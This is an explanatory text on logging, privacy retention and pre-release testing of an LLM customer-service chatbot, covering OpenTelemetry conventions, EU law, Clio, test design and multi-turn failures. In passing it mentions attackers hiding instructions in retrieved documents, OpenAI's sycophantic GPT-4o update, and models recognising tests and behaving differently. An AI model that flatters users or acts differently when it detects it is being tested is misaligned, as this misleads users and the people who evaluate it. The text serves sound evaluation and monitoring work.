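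Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, propose logging the retrieved content along with each document's identifier, rank, source and freshness, and a *hash* of each passage, which is a short code computed from the text. They want to catch attackers who hide instructions in documents, but the same fields help with ordinary mistakes. The date of the holiday page, for example, would have been an immediate clue. A hash can show that somebody has changed a page since the conversation, but it can't restore the old text.

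A log without the prompt version misleads the engineer in a different way. On 20 January somebody restored the missing line in version 39, for unrelated reasons. If the log doesn't show which version the kettle conversation used, the engineer reruns the request with the current prompt and gets 30 days every time. The complaint then looks like random variation in the model's answers, which is a reasonable explanation but the wrong one. The engineer also can't see that the errors started with version 38 and stopped with version 39, so the other affected customers are much harder to find.

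Even with a complete trace, an error may not reappear when the conversation is rerun. If a fault affects one reply in 40, there is about a 60% chance that 20 reruns will all look fine. It takes 119 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

If every vendor names its fields differently, an operator that changes its monitoring tool has to translate its old records and rebuild its charts. The OpenTelemetry project therefore publishes *semantic conventions*, which are common names and meanings for fields. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls, retrieval and tool use, and gives each field a requirement level.

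The conventions require only two fields for every model call: the kind of operation and the name of the provider. They also require the conversation identifier and the name of the requested model when the software has them. They recommend recording the model that replied, the sampling settings, the number of input and output tokens, and the reason the model stopped.

Recording the text of the conversation is optional. OpenTelemetry advises software libraries not to capture system prompts, messages or replies by default, because they are often large and sensitive. If a retailer used such a library with its default settings, the log would show that a call to a named model on 14 January took 1.9 seconds, used a certain number of tokens and ended normally, but it would not include the customer's question or the 90 days.

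The retailer must also opt in to recording the search query, the retrieved documents, and the arguments and results of tool calls. Even then, the convention requires only an identifier and a relevance score for each document. If a page is later deleted, the engineer may therefore be unable to see what the chatbot retrieved, even with a log that fully follows the convention.

OpenTelemetry describes two ways to keep the text. An operator can put it on the spans, which suits a test environment or a modest volume of data. For live systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere, with its own access rules, and putting only a reference on the span. A support engineer could then see that a search was slow without being able to read about a customer's illness. The project had not yet documented a common way to write those references, so each operator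 had to devise its own.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines an optional record that can hold inputs and outputs separately from the trace. It also defines a format for evaluation results, with the name of the measure, a score, a label such as "pass" and an explanation. An operator can use it to mark a specific reply "fail" for giving the wrong return period. Wang (2026), writing for the vendor TrueFoundry in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, points out that the format only records the verdict, which a person or another program has to reach.

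Several fields that an investigator needs have no standard name. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the project's older list of fields, has a field for the prompt's name but not for its version. It also has no field for the version of the document index, a filter's decision, the cost in money, the customer's feedback, a hand-over to staff or the later outcome. It does have a field for an agent's version, where the retailer could put a release number that covers the prompt, the index and the tools together. The retailer can also add its own fields, though another company's software won't be able to interpret them.

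The conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and Wang reports that on 21 August they still had the status "Development" and no official release. Earlier revisions renamed some fields, changing "prompt" tokens to "input" tokens, for example. If an upgrade adopts the new name and nobody updates the retailer's chart, token use will appear to fall to zero although the chatbot is running as before. This is a good reason to record the version of the conventions too, but not to wait for a final standard, because nobody can add missing fields to conversations already logged.

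### When another company runs the model

Most of these fields describe things the operator controls. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the retailer can record what it sent, what came back and how long the reply took. It can't record which server or chip handled the request, whether the supplier added instructions of its own, or what software chose the tokens. It may also see only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none of it.

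Suppliers often offer a general model name that points to whichever dated version they currently prefer, so OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model requested and the model that replied. In its example, a request for "gpt-4" gets a reply from "gpt-4-0613". An operator that stores only the requested name can miss when the supplier switches versions. OpenTelemetry also warns that the recorded provider may not be the company that made the model, because hosting platforms can pass requests on to other companies' models.

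Neither field records an unannounced change if the model name stays the same. During Anthropic's routing error of August 2025, a customer's log would presumably have shown the same model name for misrouted requests as for all the others. The retailer can look for indirect signs, such as a change in the usual length of replies or in the number of tokens the supplier charges for the same input. One sign of Claude Code's memory fault in 2026 was that usage allowances ran down quickly. Such signs can show that something has changed and when, but the retailer will usually have to ask the supplier what changed.

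The supplier also has incomplete information. It can see its servers but may not know that the retailer's policy is 30 days. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work that found developers, hosts and providers each had only part of the information. Sisodia (2026), in *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems*, reviews five recent research projects on monitoring, from the inside of the model down to the chips, and finds no system that connects their signals or gives them a common data format. Five projects are a small sample, but they illustrate how one company may hold the evidence of an overloaded server while another holds the bad answer.

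An operator can avoid much of this by running a model with published weights on its own machines. It can then record exactly which weights and software it uses, and nobody else can change them. But the operator also has to find server faults that a supplier would otherwise have to find, and the best models may not have published weights.

### Records that European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 19 requires the *provider*, broadly the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, to keep any logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system.

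The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include handling refunds, booking appointments or telling employees how much leave they have. But a chatbot that screens job applicants, assesses whether someone may receive public benefits, or sorts emergency patients by urgency may well be high-risk. The classification depends on the use, so a company can make an ordinary chatbot high-risk by giving it a new task. The Act makes exceptions for narrow procedural work, but not where the system profiles people.

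These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms the 2027 date for the listed uses. As of December 2026, the AI Act therefore does not yet require any operator to keep a chatbot's logs for six months, though other laws may require records of a medical consultation or a financial recommendation.

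Article 12 of the Act requires a system to record events for purposes such as identifying risks and following its operation after release, but it doesn't require the full text of every conversation. A high-risk chatbot could perhaps comply with a log that would be little use to an engineer diagnosing the 90-day answer.

### Records that privacy law restricts

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to the refund assistant. Its principle of *data minimisation* limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, and its principle of *storage limitation* forbids keeping data in a form that identifies people for longer than that purpose requires. The GDPR doesn't set a number of days, so the retailer has to choose one and be able to justify it.

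It is difficult to limit the personal data in chat logs because customers choose what to type. A web form for returns collects an order number and a reason from a short list, but a customer returning a kettle by chat may explain that they never opened it because they were in hospital. The retailer then holds health data, which is subject to stricter rules. A possible need for debugging is a weak justification for keeping that message for years. It is much easier to justify keeping it for 30 days, or keeping the few conversations that somebody is investigating.

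Customers can also ask for a copy of their data and, in many circumstances, for its deletion. The retailer may refuse deletion where a law obliges it to keep the record or where it needs the record for a legal claim. The AI Act's six-month minimum does not apply where data-protection law provides otherwise, which reduces the conflict between the two laws. In practice, the retailer can set different retention periods for different fields. Version numbers, response times and filter decisions reveal little about a customer once the retailer has removed the identifiers, so it can keep these fields long after it has deleted the text.

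Deletion also has to cover every copy of the conversation, including any logs held by the model's supplier or the vendor of the monitoring tool. One participant in NIST's workshops asked whether reviewers could check a system's reliability from its logs while preserving privacy, and Rao and colleagues treat the problem as unsolved.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT's logs

A court can override a deletion schedule. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and on 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered conversations that users had asked OpenAI to delete and those that privacy laws might require it to delete. The publishers argued that deleted conversations could contain evidence, since people who had used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's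 paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats.

OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, but a court order in a lawsuit required it to keep them. OpenAI objected that this forced it to break its privacy commitments to people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, but District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection in June. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and many businesses that used OpenAI's models through its programming interface. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or customers whose agreements required OpenAI to retain nothing. A retailer without such an agreement could therefore have deleted a conversation from its own log while OpenAI had to keep a copy.

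The duty to save new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to retain the logs it had already saved under the order and keep preserving data from accounts the publishers had identified.

The parties then disputed how much the publishers could read. OpenAI wanted to search a sample of 20 million older conversations and hand over only the relevant ones. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to hand over the whole sample after removing identifying details, and Stein upheld that decision in January 2026. The court considered users' privacy but found enough protection in the sample's limited size, the removal of identifying details and a protective order restricting who may see the material.

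These rulings come from one unusually large American lawsuit, and few shops will face anything similar. They still matter to any operator that promises customers deletion after 30 days, because a court may order it to keep existing records for longer but can't order it to preserve text it never recorded.

### What each way of keeping less makes impossible

*Redaction* removes names, addresses, card numbers and similar details from the text. The engineer can still read the conversation and see the 90-day error. But if the assistant confused two orders and the software replaced both order numbers with the same marker, the log no longer shows the error. Using a different marker for each number solves that problem. Software that redacts too much might also remove dates and lengths of time, including the seven weeks and the 90 days.

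Redaction often removes too little. A customer can be recognisable from an unusual story that contains no name, and Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of activity can help outsiders identify a user. Redacted text may therefore still count as personal data under the GDPR. Rao and colleagues also quote a study of real chatbot conversations in which detectors of personal information mostly missed sensitive material in sexually explicit stories. Such detectors look for identifying details, but these stories were sensitive because of their subject matter.

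*Short retention* keeps everything for a fixed period and then deletes it. This works very well for recent faults but fails when the consequence appears after the log has been deleted, as with a refund that an auditor questions after six months. It can also leave the operator without its own record of a disputed conversation. Moffatt had a screenshot of what Air Canada's chatbot had told him, and an airline that had already deleted the conversation would have had only the customer's copy to rely on.

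Restricting who may read the log has a similar effect even while the data still exist, as Anthropic found in 2025 when its privacy controls slowed the search for three bugs.

*Sampling* keeps a random share of conversations and works well for estimating rates. If 500 of 20,000 daily conversations contain a wrong answer, a 1% sample of 200 will include about five of them, and a week of samples gives a fair estimate of the error rate. But if one of those 500 customers complains, there is a 99% chance that the conversation was not kept. A sample can also miss a rare fault completely. If only 20 customers receive a particular wrong answer, there is about an 82% chance that a 1% sample includes none of them.

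The operator can improve on this by keeping, beyond 30 days, every conversation that led to a complaint, a hand-over or a refund, plus a random share of the rest. OpenTelemetry suggests fields for sampling decisions at the start of a step, such as the kind of operation, the model and the server address, but none of them can show that an answer will turn out to be wrong. The operator therefore has to hold all conversations for a short time and choose among them once any complaints, hand-overs or refunds have been recorded. It also has to keep the random share separate in its statistics, because the conversations that led to complaints would greatly exaggerate the error rate.

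### Clio: analysis without reading the conversations

*Aggregate analysis* replaces individual conversations with descriptions of large groups of them. The best-known example is Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin et al., 2024). A language model reads the conversations, so the company's analysts can study how people use Claude without reading them.

Clio first extracts *facets*, or attributes, from each conversation. Ordinary software can count the turns, and a model writes a short summary of what the user wanted, with instructions to leave out identifying details. Another program converts each summary into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Clio then groups nearby summaries using *k-means*, which starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two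 steps until the groups stop changing.

Next, a model reads a sample of summaries from each group and gives the group a title and a description, again without private details. Clio drops groups that contain too few different users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Finally, Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can move from a broad subject such as shopping to a narrower one such as returning unopened goods, and see how common each is.

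Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on nearly 20,000 synthetic conversations whose subjects they knew. It recovered the subjects with 94% accuracy, against about 5% for random guessing. Synthetic conversations are probably tidier than real ones, so accuracy on live traffic may be lower. Clio can also reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts generating spam for search engines, although each request looked fairly harmless by itself.

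The Clio paper describes several of the system's limits, some of which Rao and colleagues quote in their account of monitoring problems. Clio can't determine for certain what a user intended, and patterns among Claude's users may not hold for another product. Raising the minimum group size protects privacy better but hides more of the rare cases, which may include the most serious failures. The models that write the summaries can also make mistakes, and an analyst who never sees the conversations can't easily catch them.

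For the refund assistant, the result would depend heavily on the facets. Summarizing what customers wanted would produce a large group of conversations about returns, without showing that some customers had received the wrong answer. If the retailer instead had a model extract the return period that the assistant stated, a group of 90-day replies would appear as soon as it passed the minimum size. Somebody would have to think of extracting the return period before the retailer deleted the conversations. Once only the groups remained, an engineer could see that the error had become common in January but could not rerun any of the requests to find out why.

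## Tests before a change is released

With a complete trace of the 90-day answer, an engineer can turn the failure into a test. The retailer saves the customer's message, the order and the help pages as they stood on 14 January, and runs every new version of the assistant on them before release. Running one such test takes a few seconds. The harder parts are deciding what counts as a pass and how many tests are needed before a good result is meaningful.

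### What a test case contains

A *test case* for a chatbot has a starting state, one or more user messages, and a pass condition. For the kettle, the starting state includes the order, the help pages and today's date. The test has to fix this date instead of reading it from the server's clock. For example, if a toaster arrived on 1 March, the correct answer on 20 March might be that the customer can still return it. A test that expects this answer but uses the server's clock will start to fail in April, even though the assistant is as good as before.

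The pass condition can apply to the words of the reply, the tool calls or the final state of the database.

| What the test checks | Pass condition for the kettle | A failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Words | The reply gives 30 days as the return period, and no other period | The assistant says 30 days but refunds the card anyway |
| Tool calls | The assistant looks up the order and does not call the refund tool | The assistant promises 90 days, and the customer has not accepted yet |
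| Final state | The database still shows the order as paid, with no refund or credit | The assistant requests a refund, but the tool happens to be down |

Checks for specific words are the least reliable, because a search for "30 days" can fail a correct reply and pass a wrong one. Instead, the retailer can write a program that extracts every length of time from the reply, or have a person or another model read it.

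The advantage of checking the final state is that the assistant can reach the right result by any route. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), a set of tests for agents, includes a request to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for a customer called Bob. The database contains one flight at 500 and another at 300. The agent passes if the cheaper flight is confirmed in Bob's name at the end, whatever the agent searched for or wrote along the way. In the kettle example, the retailer also needs to check what the assistant says, because a wrong promise doesn't change the database until the customer accepts it.

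### Building a reference set

A *reference set*, often called a golden set, is a curated collection of test cases with agreed answers or pass conditions. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) recommends using 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run on every change, and keeping them under version control with the system prompt. The mix of cases should reflect what customers ask. In Commey's customer support example, 40% of the cases are about orders, 25% returns, 20% products and 10% complaints, and the other 5% are off-topic messages.

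With those shares, a set of 100 cases might contain only one about a faulty appliance, where a wrong answer could break consumer law. The team can add more of these rare but serious cases, as long as it reports them separately from the overall pass rate. Pairs of questions that look alike but need different answers are also useful. Commey gives the example of one customer who wants to return a damaged item and another who has changed their mind.

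The log is a good source of new test cases. When the retailer confirms a failure, it can add the conversation to the test set with a few rewordings, so that engineers don't fix the response to only one phrasing. The team should record where each case came from, because a set that grows only from complaints will resemble past failures more than current use.

Someone also has to keep the expected answers up to date. If the retailer cuts its return period to 14 days, the answer about the kettle is still no, but the answer for a customer who received a toaster 20 days ago changes from yes to no. Until someone updates that case, the test will still count "yes" as correct. The person who changes the policy is more likely to notice this than the engineer who runs the tests.

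A reference set also becomes less informative with use. If engineers keep adjusting the prompt until all 100 cases pass, the score mainly measures how well the prompt fits those cases. As a precaution, teams commonly hold some cases back and run them only shortly before release.

### Setting the pass mark in advance

*An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit* (King, Banks and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that directs smokers at community health centres in Utah to a service that helps people quit. The chatbot runs on GPT-4o. The team was impressed with its answers and had already tried to provoke bad ones, so the content developers proposed adding it to an existing text-message programme, but the project's leaders hesitated. Nobody had decided beforehand how good the chatbot had to be, so more testing of the same kind could not settle whether to add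 it.

The team then wrote a procedure in which a model from a different company lists 25 topics and writes four questions about each. Experts replace any that seem unrealistic, and three experts read the chatbot's 100 replies. The chatbot passes if two or more experts flag no more than five replies as problematic and the experts agree closely enough. It then faces a similar test on 50 off-topic questions. Any single expert can halt the process over a serious safety concern.

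The English version passed, with three flagged replies out of 100 on smoking and two out of 50 on other subjects. The Spanish version failed because only 68 of its 100 replies were acceptable and the experts often disagreed about which ones were. This is probably largely because some of its source documents were still in English and the test questions were machine translations. Without a fixed limit, the team might easily have released both versions and promised to improve the Spanish one later.

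A team that sees a test score before setting the passing limit can usually find a reason to accept the score. Before OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, it had to weigh its testers' unease against good quantitative results, and it had no agreed rule for how much the unease should count.

King and colleagues call their numbers pragmatic starting points, and 100 questions give only a rough measure. A chatbot that gives problematic replies 8% of the time would still have about an 18% chance of staying within the limit of five. If the team made only a trivial change after each failure, the chatbot would have about a 45% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. It therefore also makes sense to decide in advance what must change before a retest. The Utah team recommends an entirely new set of questions after most revisions.

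### Why one input gives different outputs

Replies to the same test vary partly because the model samples tokens at random. Some operators want that variety. In *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026) ran their chatbot at a temperature of 1 because lower settings made its replies too repetitive.

A model can give different outputs for the same input even at temperature zero, where the server always picks the most probable token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that regression tests commonly rely on the false assumption that the outputs will be the same. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that, at temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time and a small Llama model did so under a tenth of the time.

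The variation starts with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because 0.1 is too small to change the stored value. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the American AI company published in September 2025, attributes the varying order to changes in the *batch*, the group of requests that a server processes together. A busy server handles bigger batches, and the software adds up the numbers in a different order for a big batch than for a small one because that is faster. This changes the last digits of the result. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the difference can swap their ranking, which may change the rest of the reply.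 The answer about the kettle can therefore depend on how many other people are using the same model at that moment. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because a chip's many cores finish their work at unpredictable moments, but when the company repeated one large calculation 1,000 times on the same chip, the result was identical every time.

To measure the effect, the company asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, though all 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the company switched to software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

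That software is slower. In the company's speed test with a smaller model, a job took 42 seconds instead of the usual 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, an open-source program for running models, and recommends the deterministic setting mainly for debugging. A retailer that runs its own model can use the setting, but one that rents a model depends on what the supplier offers.

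Both birthplaces were correct, which is a good reason to test facts rather than exact wording. Repeatable output also has limited value for customers, because they don't type the test's exact words.

### What a score of 90% can mean

Because replies vary, a team has to run each case several times. The results can be summarised with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, or *pass^k*, the chance that all *k* succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^k and pass^k is *p*^k. pass@k suits tasks where someone can check several attempts and keep the best one, such as writing a short program. pass^k is more relevant to the refund assistant, because the kettle customer gets a single reply and acts on it.

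Suppose two assistants both score 90% on a reference set of 100 cases. The first always passes the same 90 cases and fails the other 10. The second has a 90% chance of passing each case.

| | Score on one run | Cases passed on all eight of eight runs | Change in the score from run to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 90 cases every time, fails ten every time | 90% | 90% | None |
| Passes every case nine times in ten | 90% | 43% | Typically about three points either way |

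If customers ask the same mix of questions as the test, both assistants give 100 wrong answers per 1,000 conversations, but they need different repairs. The first fails the same ten cases each time, so an engineer can examine them and may find that they all concern gift cards. The second assistant's failures will mostly be different tomorrow, so passing a case today is weak evidence that it will answer that case correctly again. Its score can also drop from 92% to 88% without any change to the system, which makes any rule that compares scores less reliable.

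The measure pass^k and GPT-4o's steep drop between one attempt and eight on retail tasks both come from tau-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which a model plays the customer of a shop or an airline and a program checks the final state of the database. The benchmark repeats the same task under the same conditions, whereas real customers vary their wording and tools sometimes fail.

Gupta tested those conditions too, using 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The tests covered two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, each with two ways of organising the agent's work. Gupta ran every combination twice, with three levels of rewording and with or without deliberate faults in the tools. A further experiment on single types of fault brought the total to 1,280 runs. Gemini's pass rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% when the request contained paraphrases,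 irrelevant details and corrections. Pass rates were lower when tools refused requests because there were too many (93.75%) than when they timed out (98.75%).

The drop with rewording is 14 more failures in 160 runs on only 20 tasks, so its exact size is uncertain. Two runs per task are also too few to say much about consistency. Gupta claims that single-run scores overstate reliability by 20 to 40%, but the largest gap in the published breakdown by subject is an overstatement of about 17% (87.5% on one run against 75% on both). The method is still useful to the retailer, which could add a typing error or an irrelevant story about a birthday to each case and check that the refund decision stays the same.

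### How many cases it takes to see a regression

Suppose the refund assistant passes 80% of cases and the retailer wants to know whether a new prompt lowers this to 77%. The usual convention accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the *significance level*) and asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real fall (the *power*). If each version answers its own random cases, the number needed per version is approximately

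*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two pass rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance and power. For 80% and 77%, this gives about 2,940 cases per version. The difference is squared in the bottom line, so small falls are very expensive to detect. A fall from 80% to 60% needs only about 80 cases per version.

The retailer can avoid most of this work by testing both versions on the same cases. Only the cases where one version passes and the other fails then provide evidence of a difference. If the versions disagree on 10% of cases, about 870 cases are enough. On average, the old version alone passes 57 of the 870 and the new version alone passes 30, and this imbalance is the evidence of a regression.

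Variation in the output reduces the saving. If every case has a 90% chance of passing, two runs of the same assistant disagree on 18% of cases. With disagreement on 20% of cases, the retailer would need about 1,740 cases to detect the same three-point fall. Running each case several times and averaging the results helps, but running 100 cases 30 times still cannot show how the assistant handles other questions.

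Commey suggests, as a rule of thumb, 400 to 600 cases per version to detect a five-point difference in pass rate. That is about right for an assistant that passes 95% of the time, but at 80% the formula gives about 1,090. The recommended reference set of 50 to 200 cases will therefore catch a badly broken prompt but miss many smaller regressions, such as the 3% drop that Anthropic found in Claude Code. A retailer could run a small set on every change and a much larger one before releasing a new model or an important prompt. These figures hold only if the scores are correct.

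King and colleagues want new questions after each revision, but a paired comparison needs the same questions for both versions. The retailer can do both by writing new questions and running the old and new versions on them, provided the supplier still offers the old model.

### When a better prompt makes things worse

Operators often edit a system prompt without running any tests, especially when the new line looks harmless. Commey tested such additions on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, running on a desktop computer. The models had to extract data in a strict format, answer questions from supplied sources with citations, and follow formatting instructions. Commey ran 30 cases of each type of task with a basic prompt and four expanded ones.

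When Commey added generic rules to the user's message, Qwen's passes on the questions with sources fell from 26 out of 30 to nine, but its passes on data extraction rose from four to 22. With a longer "improved" system prompt, Qwen passed all 30 extraction tests but only 16 of the questions with sources. Llama 3, by contrast, did slightly better on the questions with sources with the generic rules, passing 22 instead of 19.

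The fall from 26 to nine is much too large to be explained by chance, but a change of three cases out of 30 could easily be. The study is also limited because Commey ran each case once, wrote the prompts, tasks and checks alone, and used models far weaker than those in most commercial products. The checks on sourced answers looked for citation marks and expected terms, so some of the failures may have been correct answers without a citation. A team should still run the whole reference set after any edit to the prompt, because an improvement in one kind of task is little evidence of how the others changed.

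### Conversations of several turns

Customers rarely put everything in one message. The kettle customer might ask whether they can return a kettle, then add that it is still in its box, and mention the seven weeks only at the end. If the assistant assumes a recent delivery and says yes at the start, it may stick to that answer even after learning about the seven weeks. A test that gives all the facts in one message won't reveal this problem.

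Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much worse models perform when a user gives an instruction over several messages. They took 600 instructions from existing tests of programming, database queries, tool calls, arithmetic, table captions and summaries, and cut each into pieces. For example, a problem about a boy making snowballs became five messages, the first with the question and each of the others with one fact. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The researchers ran 15 models ten times on the instructions in each format they tested, for more than 200,000 conversations.

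Every model did worse on every task when the information came in pieces over several messages, and scores fell by an average of 39% from the single-message score. Rewording explains little of this, because models kept about 95% of their score when they received all the pieces as a list in one message. The models could often still do the task, as scores in a model's best runs on an instruction (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, but the gap between its best and worst runs (the 10th percentile) more than doubled, to about 50 points. Models tended to propose a full answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on that answer even after the user had supplied the missing facts.

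Setting the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's gap between good and bad runs from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the user sent a single message, but the gap stayed at around 30 in the longer conversations. Repeating the user's earlier messages at every turn raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59% to 65%. Restating all of them at the end raised it to 77%, compared with 93% for a single message, but there is no way to tell in advance which message will be the customer's last.

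Newer models lose somewhat less accuracy. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the loss shrank from 39% to 33% when Laban's team retested recent models, and that some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming. Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models misread what the user wants rather than lack the ability to do it. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that performance on arithmetic partly recovers when the model no longer sees its own earlier replies, which fits the idea that its mistakes mislead it. Training can help. Li (2026), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, rewarded models for holding back when they lacked information, and reports that scores on tests of this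 kind rose from 62.6% to 75.1%.

The refund assistant also searches documents, and Handa and Azad (2026) studied this combination of conversation and search in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* They split 750 questions into clues and ran 1.5 million conversations with ten models and several search methods. Answer quality fell by an average of 11.7% when the search used everything the user had said so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest message. The larger drop makes sense because a search for "it's still in the box" is unlikely to find the returns policy. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, lost only 0.7 points on a 100-point scale, whereas the model with the best single-message score lost 5.4. A retailer therefore can't choose a model for conversations by its score on single questions.

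Results from real conversations also show a drop in performance, but they are harder to interpret. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses patients' actual questions and follow-ups, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. The follow-up questions may have been harder. Laban's design rules this out because it uses the same task in both formats.

### Simulated users and real people

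A *simulated user* is a language model that plays the user in a test conversation. In the kettle example, its instructions might be to ask for a refund, give the delivery date only if asked, and argue once if the assistant refuses. The retailer can run thousands of such conversations overnight, with no risk to a customer. But the simulated user can make mistakes, such as giving the wrong date, and the test then records a failure that the assistant didn't cause. When Laban and colleagues read several hundred of their conversations, they found errors by the simulated user or the scoring software in fewer than 5%, and errors that counted against the tested model in fewer than 2%.

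Simulated users can also be too easy for a chatbot to handle. Kuhlmeier and colleagues created 48 artificial patients, varying their age, severity of depression, openness to suggestions and attitude to chatbots. Their chatbot completed all seven phases of the therapy session with all of them. Ten clinical experts each read three to six of the transcripts. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated the patients' authenticity at 2.75 on average and their difficulty at 1.23. The patients were often highly compliant, for instance when asked to name activities they enjoyed, which many people with depression find difficult. The sessions revealed weaknesses in the chatbot, such as poor judgement about whether an activity was suitable, but they offer little evidence that it could handle a patient who resists.

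Laban and colleagues believe that their simulation understates the problem, because every simulated user eventually supplies all the information and never wanders off the subject. A 2025 study of medical advice, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, supports the concern that simulated users are too cooperative. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any source they liked.

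The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. The models chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, and their users in less than 44.2%. People left out details the model needed or did not pick out the right suggestion from its replies. Neither benchmarks of medical knowledge nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures. All three models are now old, so newer ones may give different percentages. The study still shows that testing a model alone, or with a cooperative partner, can miss problems that appear when ordinary people use it. The retailer could look for similar problems by watching a few dozen real customers try to return a kettle through its chatbot.

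### Replaying past conversations

A *replay test* runs a new version of the chatbot on messages that real customers sent to the old one. These include spelling mistakes, half-finished sentences and questions that test authors are unlikely to invent. Using real messages may also reduce the risk that the model recognises the test and behaves differently.

Replay works best on a customer's first message, because later messages depend on what the old assistant said. Suppose the old assistant asked when the kettle arrived and the customer replied "seven weeks ago". If the new version asks for the order number instead, the recorded reply no longer makes sense. The retailer can avoid this by giving the new version the recorded conversation up to a certain point and scoring only its next reply. But the history then includes the old version's mistakes. If the old assistant had already promised 90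 days, the replay shows whether the new version can correct that promise, but not whether it would have made the same one. A simulated user could continue the conversation from the point where the two versions diverge, although this test would have the usual weaknesses of simulated users.

Tool calls in a replay must run against a copy of the shop's database, or they will issue real refunds. The copy should show each order as it was on the day of the conversation. The retailer also needs permission to use its customers' messages in tests, and it can replay only conversations it has not yet deleted.

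Recorded replies help staff decide which conversations to read, even though the old assistant's replies may be wrong. If the retailer replays 5,000 first messages and a program finds that the two versions state different return periods in 60 of them, staff can check those 60 against the policy in an afternoon. This method misses every conversation in which both versions make the same mistake, such as telling the customer 90 days because the holiday page is still in the index.

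## Scoring answers with people and with model judges

Staff can read 60 replies in an afternoon, but the refund assistant handles 20,000 conversations a day. To estimate what share goes wrong, the retailer can have people score a sample or use a *model judge*, a language model that scores another model's answers. Either way, the retailer first has to define a good answer.

### What "helpful" could mean

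*Results-Actionability Gap* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) separates four terms that people often confuse. A *construct* is the quality in question, such as the helpfulness of the retailer's refund assistant. A *measurement* is a way of observing that quality, such as a survey or an expert's opinion. A *metric* is a measurement that produces a number, so an expert's written comments on a reply are a measurement but not a metric. A *criterion* is the standard that the result has to meet.

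Helpfulness could mean at least three different things to the retailer, and each gives a different score. The criteria in the table are invented.

| | Satisfied customer | Correct policy | Closed ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | The customer is happy with the answer | The reply applies the returns policy correctly | The customer's problem is settled |
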